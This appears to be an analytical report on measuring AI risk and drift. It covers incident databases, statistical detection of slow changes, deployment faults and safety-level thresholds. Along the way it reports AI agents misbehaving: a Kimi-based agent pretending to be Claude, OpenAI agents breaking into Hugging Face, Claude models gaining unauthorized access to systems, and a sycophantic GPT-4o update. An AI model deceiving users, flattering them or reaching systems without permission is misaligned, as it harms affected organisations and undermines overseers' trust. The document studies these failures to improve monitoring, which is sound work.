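The later figures look even less like a steady rise in risk. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, a 94% increase, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The daily rate was about 10.0 in February and March, 5.3 in June and 9.9 in July, so the July increase only returned it to roughly its earlier level. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written news brief, gives a slightly higher rate of 11.3 a day for the 30 days to August 7 and calls it a record.

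OpenAI's Codex had about three times as many weekly users in early June as in early March, yet the observatory's daily rate of recorded incidents had fallen by nearly half, so incidents did not simply follow the use of agents. The products may have become safer. People may also have stopped posting about behavior that no longer surprised them, or the observatory may have changed its searches. News of the break-in at Hugging Face could have renewed interest in July. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases, so a change in their habits could change the overall rate.

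The number of recorded incidents also depends on how honest the models are. People discovered several incidents in *Scheming in the wild* when an AI system admitted what it had done. In one, an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi pretended for seven hours to be Claude Opus and then confessed. An update that made models more willing to admit mistakes would therefore increase the count, and one that made them better at deception would reduce it. Confessions are also weak evidence, because a sycophantic model may agree with a user who falsely accuses it.

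### Comparing a database with mandatory reports

When two lists of incidents overlap, the overlap can be used to estimate roughly how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 100, and ten appear on both. The second list includes a sixth of the incidents on the first, so if it includes a sixth of all incidents, there were about 600 in total. The small overlap between the observatory's cases and the AI Incident Database likewise suggests that many agent failures are on neither list. This method usually underestimates the total, because dramatic cases tend to appear on both lists.

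California allows a more direct check because companies that test driverless cars there must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database. The state received as many as 22 collision reports in a month, while the database never gained more than four incidents in a month.

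The researchers borrowed an approach from epidemiology, where health agencies use incomplete case counts to judge what phase an outbreak is in. They defined six phases for a type of AI incident: no known cases, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic without effective controls, endemic with controls, and rare with controls. They then assigned every month to a phase twice, once from the database and once from the state's reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would produce 9.7%, given how often each phase appeared. Cohen's kappa compares the excess over chance with the largest excess possible:

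κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A value this close to zero means that the database gave almost no information about the phase in the state's record. Part of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, which put those months in a phase that the state's record never entered. In the other 39 months the two agreed 13 times, or a third of the time, which is somewhat better than the roughly one fifth expected by chance but still a poor basis for a decision about safety.

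Delay does not explain the mismatch either. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and shifting one of them by up to six months in either direction raised it to no more than 0.20. An algorithm that looks for dates when a series moves to a new level found five in the state's record and three in the database, with only two in common. The database missed a shift in early 2020, when the pandemic probably disrupted testing.

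Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better than the algorithm by reading the reports behind the count. Using the database alone, they identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. This is encouraging, but the researchers had also studied the state's data, so the test was not blind. Their interpretation assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, and therefore that changes in the count mainly reflect miles driven. Waymo's school-bus fault is a counterexample, because a routine software update introduced it.

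### A single break in the deepfake record

No government agency counts deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues had nothing to check the database's deepfake incidents against. They examined 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and tried to adjust for use and publicity. They used the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub as a proxy for use, gradually giving older bookmarks less weight. They used the number of Google searches for "deepfake" as a proxy for publicity.

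The algorithm divided the adjusted series into three periods. The first two were both low, so the researchers treated them as one, leaving a single transition in March 2022. For the next 43 months the adjusted level stayed above its long-term average, by 0.43 standard deviations. The raw count did not surge until 2023, so the adjustment made the change appear about a year earlier.

The result held under different settings, such as how fast old bookmarks lost weight. But every version used the same database, so if its editors had started looking harder for deepfakes in 2022, a break would have appeared there in all of them. GitHub bookmarks are also a weak measure of use, because they don't count fraudsters who use phone apps. If use of these apps grew faster than bookmarks did, part of the apparent rise in risk would be a rise in use.

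An algorithm of this kind describes any series as a set of levels, so it can make a gradual climb look like a step. The nearly flat line after March 2022 is some evidence that this change really was a step. Abraham and colleagues conclude that such statistics can help experts organize their judgment but cannot replace it.

### When one search uncovers several old events

Reporting delays affect counts for recent months most, because many incidents from those months have not yet reached the database. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days. Epidemiologists correct for such delays by nowcasting, which means estimating the final count from the cases reported so far. If half of all cases usually arrive within six months, an analyst who has 30 cases from six months ago can expect about 60 in the end. The correction works only while the pattern of delays stays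 the same, and a single search through old records can change that pattern.

Suppose a company's agents enter other organizations' computers without permission twice a month, and nobody notices for 18 months. The company then searches its logs, finds half of the 36 cases, and starts monitoring well enough to catch every new one. A record sorted by disclosure date shows nothing for 18 months, then 18 incidents at once, then two a month. A record sorted by event date shows one a month before the search and two a month afterward, which looks like a doubling of the rate even though only detection improved.

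A milder version of this happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Other developers then looked for similar cases and, according to Matias and Zhang, quickly found some that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, noted in August that Anthropic had reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to organizations' working systems. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed them on July 30 and that the evaluations involved dated back to April.

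All four break-ins were disclosed within two weeks in July, but they happened over a period that began in April. Publicity about one case leads other companies to search for similar ones, so disclosures can cluster even when the events do not. Counting these break-ins by disclosure date therefore makes agents seem to have suddenly become more dangerous in July.

Some of the summer's cases will appear later in the AI Incident Database's totals than in the news. According to Atherton's roundup, which includes the Hugging Face break-in, several other agent incidents from around the end of July missed the cutoff and will count toward the next batch. To tell whether a rise in recorded incidents reflects more harm or more searching, an analyst needs to know when each event happened, when it was discovered, when it became public and how far back the company searched. Logs that the company has already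 deleted cannot add incidents to any of these series.

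## How a slow change across updates is detected or missed

Incident databases record harm late, and what they record depends on who was looking for it, so a developer that wants to notice a slow change early has to measure the system's behavior directly. It can classify a sample of real conversations or run the same test requests on every version. Either method easily finds large changes in common behavior, but many of the worst harms are rare, and small changes in rare behavior are much harder to find.

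### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose that one conversation in 1,300 could seriously distort a user's picture of reality, as researchers estimated for Claude, and that an update raises this rate by 10%. An analyst takes a sample of equal size from the old version and the new one. The analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For rare events, the number of conversations needed from each version is roughly

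n ≈ 7.85 × (2 + r) ÷ (p × r²)

Here p is the old rate, r is the relative rise, and 7.85 follows from the two error rates the analyst chose. The formula gives about 2.1 million conversations per version. In samples of that size, the old version would produce about 1,645 severe cases and the new one about 1,810. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 59, so the gap of 165 is only just large enough to detect.

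| Rise from 1 in 1,300 | Conversations needed per version |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.4 million |
| 10% | 2.1 million |
| 50% | 100,000 |
| 100% | 31,000 |

Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many conversations. If a behavior occurs in 8% of conversations, about 19,000 conversations per version would be enough to detect a 10% relative rise, to 8.8%.

A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day handles about 2.1 million in half an hour, so a large developer has enough data to detect a slow change if it pays for a model to classify the conversations. An outside researcher who sends 10,000 requests to each version would probably notice a change only if the rate tripled.

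These figures are also optimistic because they assume that conversations are independent and that the classifier is perfect. One troubled user may account for dozens of conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors would make up about 40% of the flagged cases. A 10% rise in real cases would then raise the flagged rate by only about 6%, and the analyst would need about 3.5 million conversations per version to detect it. An analyst who tracks 20 behaviors in this way should also expect one false alarm per update.

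### When a test finds nothing

Many safety tests produce no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence. A test of 1,000 requests with no harmful answers is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 harmful answers a day across 100 million daily conversations.

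Two clean tests in a row are weak evidence that the rate of a behavior hasn't changed. If an update raised the rate from one in 100,000 requests to one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests would still find no cases about 90% of the time.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a test in which nothing goes wrong. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request it nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by sending the request many times or, for one specific answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

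Their forecast then takes three steps:

1. They measure the elicitation probability p of each request in a test set of 100 to 1,000 requests and keep the ten highest.
2. They convert each of these into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of how rare such a risky request is.
3. They extend the line to the number of requests expected in deployment and read off the highest probability that any of them is likely to have.

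In a hypothetical example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁶ probability of eliciting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

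Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on several Claude models, using requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

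That is accurate enough to separate many one-in-a-thousand risks from one-in-a-million risks, but far too coarse to detect a 10% rise. For slow changes, the measurement may be more useful than the forecast. If the highest elicitation probabilities on a fixed set of requests rise from one version to the next, a developer can see that the system is becoming more likely to give a harmful answer before it gives one. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring a live system in a similar way.

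The method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, but attackers adapt and users find new uses. The largest simulated deployments were also only about a thousand times the size of the test sets, because checking a forecast for billions of requests was impractical.

### Adding up small deviations

A developer that monitors a system continuously can detect a slow change better than one that makes a single before-and-after comparison. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would each look like noise.

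Suppose a developer classifies 130,000 conversations every week. At a rate of one in 1,300, it expects 100 severe cases, and it wants to know if the number rises to 110. It sets a reference value halfway between the two, at 105. Each week it adds the amount by which the count exceeds 105 to a running sum, or subtracts the shortfall, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 105)

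Here xₜ is the count in week t and Sₜ is the running sum. The developer investigates when the sum passes a limit, in this case 30. In the following invented series, an update at the end of week 4 raises the true average to 110:

| Week | Severe cases | Difference from 105 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 107 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 94 | −11 | 0 |
| 4 | 101 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 112 | +7 | 7 |
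| 6 | 106 | +1 | 8 |
| 7 | 115 | +10 | 18 |
| 8 | 109 | +4 | 22 |
| 9 | 104 | −1 | 21 |
| 10 | 118 | +13 | 34 |

Weekly counts that average 100 normally vary by about 10 in either direction, so none of these weeks stands out alone. But the sum passes the limit in week 10. It was last at zero in week 4, so the developer can date the change to around week 4 and suspect the update released then.

A lower limit catches a rise sooner but produces more false alarms. If the counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the averages are roughly these:

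| Limit | Weeks to detect a rise to 110 | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 2 years |
| 40 | 8 | 6 years |
| 50 | 10 | 18 years |

A simpler rule, to investigate any week with more than 130 cases, would give a false alarm about every 14 years but take 44 weeks on average to detect the same rise. The CUSUM with a limit of 50 gives fewer false alarms and detects the rise sooner.

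If each tracked behavior produces one false alarm in two years, a developer tracking 50 behaviors would get one every two or three weeks. Engineers who keep finding nothing may stop investigating. The chart also doesn't distinguish the effect of an update from a change in users. The sum would rise in the same way if more people started bringing personal crises to the chatbot.

This depends on the expected count staying at 100. If the developer recalculated it every month from the most recent weeks, it would rise along with the actual count, and the sum would keep falling back to zero.

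### Ten small steps

Developers face the same problem when they compare each new version only with the one before. Suppose a developer accepts any update that raises the rate of some harmful behavior by no more than 5%. Ten updates that each raise the rate by 5% would all pass, but together they would raise it by 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), for example from one conversation in 1,300 to one in 800.

Carefully testing each update against the previous one would hardly help, because detecting a 5% rise from one in 1,300 takes 8.4 million conversations per version. Using the original system as a fixed baseline is safer and takes fewer conversations. Comparing the tenth update with it would take only about 68,000 per version, because the difference is much larger.

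Changes add up across updates when something consistently pushes the rate in one direction, such as a training reward for answers that users like. If updates were as likely to lower the rate as to raise it, most of the changes would cancel out.

Fixed baselines also have problems. Test requests from two years ago may no longer resemble what people ask, and the old model may no longer be available. If a newer model now grades the answers, the analyst has to regrade the old answers with it, or a change in the grader will look like a change in the system. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging deployed systems by their costs and risks, recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh set that follows current use.

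Companies that build on someone else's model can set fixed limits instead. Chishti and colleagues propose that these companies write down what their application needs, for instance that more than 95% of generated database code passes a set of tests, and refuse any update that falls short. A fixed limit doesn't shift with each update, but a system can get worse without falling below it. If the pass rate fell from 99% to 96%, the system would fail four times as often and still meet the limit.

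### Counting changed outcomes

An average can also stay the same while many individual results change. Abbas and colleagues therefore measure the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions:

D = share of requests x for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

The function g records what the system did with a request, such as answering it, declining it, passing it to a person or authorizing a payment. If 40 of 1,000 requests newly succeed and 40 newly fail, the average success rate stays the same, but D is 8% because 80 outcomes changed, and someone can read the 40 new failures. A high D is not necessarily bad, because an update is supposed to change some outcomes. D misses a change from a good answer to a bad one if g records both as answered, so Abbas and colleagues advise scoring correctness separately.

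Comparing two versions on the same requests, one by one, also makes small declines easier to detect. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 requests right and the new one gets 880, because 35 requests newly fail and 15 newly succeed. If an analyst treats the totals as two separate samples, a difference this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. If the analyst looks only at the 50 requests whose results changed, a split as uneven as 35 to 15 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

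Some outcomes change without any known change to the system. In the trial by Chishti and colleagues, a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but ordinary randomness could also explain the failure. A developer can estimate how much of D is noise by running the old version several times and comparing the results.

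### When the tests measure something else

None of OpenAI's release checks measured sycophancy, so larger samples would not have stopped its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The offline tests and the A/B test looked good. Expert testers did not name sycophancy, but some worried about a change in tone and style and some felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to these concerns, completed the release on April 25 and began the rollback on April 28.

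The A/B test was misleading here. People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so the fault itself probably improved the ratings. Testing ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident that it should release the update.

OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this research part of its release process. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy and block a release over behavioral problems, even when the A/B results are good and the concern rests on a tester's judgment. This policy would have worked in April 2025. How well it works in general depends on how often testers feel the same unease about updates that turn out to be harmless, which OpenAI has not published.

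*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) separates failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a known test would have caught if anyone had run it. The GPT-4o update looks like the second kind. Of 36 public AI failures that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent, meaning people discovered them only through complaints, audits or manual checks, often weeks or months later. The sample is small and, because it includes only public failures, omits any that nobody noticed. In one case Bajaj cites, a system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five periods while the variety of its answers fell 6.5-fold.

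### Goblins in GPT-5

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors, a harmless example of drift across several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company noticed the habit and traced its cause.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. It included "goblin" only because a safety researcher had come across the word a few times and asked for it to be checked. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found the increases especially alarming.

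The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI checked which users were getting them. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality at the time, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned them about 80 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI had used a reward during training to encourage this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, that reward favored answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them.

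The habit then spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality. When OpenAI tracked the words during training, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which some rewarded answers became examples for later training and made the model more likely to write similar ones. OpenAI withdrew the personality in mid-March 2026, and use of the words dropped. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, used them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the words.

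The difficulty in this case was knowing which word to count. Sample size was not a problem, because a program can easily count a word in every response and a 175% rise is very large. OpenAI could compare the frequency of every word between versions, but in a sample that large almost every word will show a statistically significant change, and someone still has to decide which changes matter. A slightly greater tendency to agree with users could spread through training in the same way, and counting any single word would not reveal it.

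### Faults in a small part of the traffic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the model, whose weights had not changed.

The first fault, which began on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, where the answers were worse. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29, engineers made a routine, unrelated change to how they distribute traffic among servers, which made the fault more common. Two days later, it peaked at 16% of requests, twenty times the initial share.

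The early stage would have been almost impossible to detect from the overall failure rate. Suppose that Claude normally fails 10% of test tasks and that a misdirected request is ten percentage points more likely to fail. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the overall failure rate rises by 0.08 points, and detecting this would take about 2.2 million test tasks before the change and as many after it. If 16% are misdirected, about 5,900 on each side would be enough. The tests would have helped only if their requests had passed through the same faulty routing as users' requests.

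The fault was much worse for some users than the average suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Counting the users who got several bad answers in a row might have revealed the fault earlier than averaging over requests.

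The two other faults began on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's choices. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024, and the workaround had unintentionally hidden a deeper fault. That fault began to affect users when the engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround.

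Anthropic gives several reasons why its monitoring missed all this:

- Its tests did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- The results of those tests were noisy.
- Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory.
- Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.
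- When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change.

Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve users. The following spring it again struggled to reproduce complaints, this time about Claude Code. Those faults were in the product and did not affect the API, so a test that called the model directly would probably have missed them. Anthropic's own staff were also less likely to notice one of the faults, a bug that made Claude forgetful, because an internal experiment and an unrelated display change hid it in most of their sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version. It also runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and removes lines one at a time to measure each one's effect.

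### Did GPT-4 get worse?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early attempt to measure drift from the outside, shows how easily a change in behavior can look like a loss of ability. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. However, its score on questions that required combining several facts rose from 1% to 38%.

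*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the paper's first version, argued that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behavior, not the loss of capability that many people took it to prove. The June version had begun putting explanatory text around its code, and the coding test counted this as a failure without checking whether the code was correct. The mathematics test contained only primes. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither version was really working out whether a number was prime.

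Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The March version correctly identified about 70% of the composites, which seems to contradict the critics. The results probably differ because the critics excluded numbers with factors below 30, while numbers picked at random are often divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and so are easy to recognize as composite.

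The revised results therefore show a real decline on this task, but they suggest that most of it came from the June version not following the instruction to think step by step. The March version followed it, with answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version usually gave a bare yes or no, averaging four characters. Without the instruction, the March version's accuracy was only 60%, not far above the June version's 51%. The study does not show how well the June version would have done if it had written out its reasoning.

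The distinction would not have helped a company whose software depended on the old behavior. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most of its measures had improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Chen and colleagues also reported an early form of the changed-outcome share. On the prime-number test, about 60% of answers differed between the March and June versions of both GPT-4, which became less accurate, and the older GPT-3.5, which became more accurate.

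### What outsiders can compare

An outsider repeating this kind of study needs to know which version is answering, and needs access to an older version and permission to test both. Abraham and Bucknall found gaps in all three areas in their August 2026 study of silent updates.

All nine developers in the paper give their models versioned names, but only five document how a customer can stay on a fixed version. Two publish a list of the exact versions that their general model names currently refer to. None of the seven that also run a comparable chatbot discloses which exact version the chatbot uses. Eight keep a public record of changes, mostly covering launches and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) document changes in the behavior of existing versions, and two point out changes that affect safety.

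Services withdraw older versions on different schedules. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September 10. After that, a researcher who had used it as a baseline on those services would have had only saved answers to compare with newer versions. Six of the nine developers have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it, usually because they ban using the service to compete with the developer.

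Abraham and Bucknall scored companies on how much they disclose, not on how often they make undisclosed changes, and the developers earned 44% of the available points on average. The study shows that better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents. A tester who records the hash can confirm months later that the system is identical to the one they tested. None of the other fifteen companies in the study offers an equivalent.

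## How safety thresholds turn gradual change into steps

An outsider who cannot compare two versions of a system directly has to rely on the developer's assessment. For the most dangerous abilities, developers often publish that assessment as a level. For example, if the thresholds between levels are scores of 100 and 200, a model can improve from 110 to 190 and stay at the same level, while an improvement from 99 to 101 moves it up.

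Developers know a model's capability only roughly, so the safety level also depends on how they treat uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 100 and tests put a model at 90, with a margin of error of 5. The developer can rule out that the model has reached the threshold. If the next model also scores 90, but on a new test with a margin of 15, the developer can no longer rule that out. A cautious developer will then raise the safety level, even though capability has not changed.

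The scoring rule can have the same effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly. OpenAI also reports a score of 90%, which counts refusals as correct because a refusal may hide knowledge that a user could extract another way. Counting 16 refusals as correct therefore moved the model from well below the threshold to well above it. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some of its biology scores to safety training, which made Astra refuse more often.

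### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels that trigger safeguards, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, High means that a model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting serious flaws. An internal Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership review the evidence.

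At first, OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for its models stayed the same while their capability grew. OpenAI described GPT-5-Codex as stronger in cybersecurity than earlier models but placed it below the High threshold. It later placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High too, although it called that model's cyber capabilities "significantly stronger".

The level changed on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the new model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests:

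- On professional-level hacking puzzles, it did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On CVE-Bench, which measures how consistently a model exploits flaws in web applications, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87%.
- On simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8. A model needs only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario, so one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of passing.

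GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached the High threshold because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI tests consistency with CVE-Bench. With three runs on each of 34 challenges, a difference of three percentage points is about three successful runs out of 102, which could easily be chance. The network scenarios are better evidence of a real advance. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex found, analyzed and exploited a modified program without the memory addresses that earlier models had needed as a hint.

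OpenAI wrote that it was applying the High level as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, left out this qualification when he posted that the model "hits 'high'", as Fortune reported. Outside tests by the security company Irregular gave mixed results. Compared with GPT-5.2-Codex, the new model did better in simulated network attacks (86% against 68%), about the same at evading detection, and slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%).

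On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. In February, OpenAI had treated a model as High based on the same degree of uncertainty. This time it did not yet assign the Critical level, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent. Much of the practical change therefore came before the declared level changed on September 1.

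A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser from previously unknown flaws. Experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke the security of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

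The definition leaves room for judgement because it does not specify how many systems count as "many". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of tests may have used different targets and time limits, so they do not necessarily conflict. Even so, another evaluator could have concluded from the same evidence that the threshold had not yet been met.

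Irregular's test of long attacks, CyScenarioBench, shows how much can change within a level:

| Model | Declared cyber level | CyScenarioBench challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | treated as High | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 9 of 10 |

The larger gain came between the two models at High. Irregular may have changed the test or its methods between February and September, so the comparison is approximate.

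AISI tracks cyber capability on a continuous scale. It estimates how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete, and how quickly that time doubles. Almost seven months passed between OpenAI's first use of its High level and its declaration of Critical. In that period, task length would have grown about 3.3-fold if it doubled every four months, or about 1.8-fold if it doubled every eight. OpenAI's levels would have looked the same in either case. They also didn't change that spring, when the best models began to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

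### What thresholds are good for

A threshold lets a company decide what it will do before it has a valuable product ready to sell. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, when its models were far from these levels. Before any model reached High in cybersecurity, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model might reach it. When Astra's results came in, OpenAI had definitions to apply and could announce its conclusion the next day.

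The level also lets outsiders check what a company does, because a company that declares a model Critical has to show that the matching safeguards exist. A general promise to take more care as capability grows doesn't specify when the company must act. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers, and trained it to refuse attempts to get around its cyber restrictions. In a test of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

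Thresholds only partly explain these steps. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and Astra's possible level as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment. Safeguards can also change within a level. OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch after February.

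The main weakness is that the company usually writes the scale, runs the tests and decides the result, even though a higher level can delay its own product. Even a developer with no conflict of interest would struggle to choose the right thresholds. For one biology test, in which models predict how changes to a protein affect its function, OpenAI set a threshold of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 experts. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI says the threshold was difficult to choose and is preliminary.

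There is also no accepted method for converting a capability score into a probability of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, compares AI with nuclear power. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by listing the ways a reactor can fail and assigning a probability to each, but there is no such bounded list for a general-purpose AI system. The EU's Code of Practice calls on developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note that the Code does not define the phrase and that experts disagree about what the state of the art is.

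### A level that rises with incidents

A scale can also be based on incidents that have happened instead of on what a model can do. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, uses a scale from Level 0 to Level 5 to rate signs that people are losing control of AI. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three groups of incidents at Level 2: the break-in at Hugging Face, the unauthorized access by Claude models, and the behavior of agents in AISI's cyber tests. Incidents reach this level when they spread from a test environment to real systems and several of them show the same kind of warning sign.

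An outside body does the rating, which is an advantage, but the level can rise just because people use more AI, as an incident count can. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, of which six were affected, or about one in 23,500. If runs were independent, a company that carried out 10,000 would have a 35% chance of at least one case, and one that carried out 141,006 would almost certainly have at least one.

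The Institute asks whether the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic mean that both companies' models have crossed the same capability threshold. OpenAI's report that earlier models gave up when they met the same obstacle in the test environment supports this explanation. However, the incidents also shared conditions unrelated to capability: some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet.

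### Anthropic's measures of automated research

Anthropic has begun to publish a continuous figure alongside its thresholds, the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

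The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

The index also turns gradual change into steps, because a piece of work either counts as led by Claude or does not. Suppose degrees of automation follow a bell curve that moves steadily past the point where AL4 begins. A move of 1.7 standard deviations would raise the share above that point from 1% to 26%. A second move of the same size would raise it to 85%, and a third to almost 100%. A steady trend would therefore appear as successive gains of 25, 59 and 15 percentage points.

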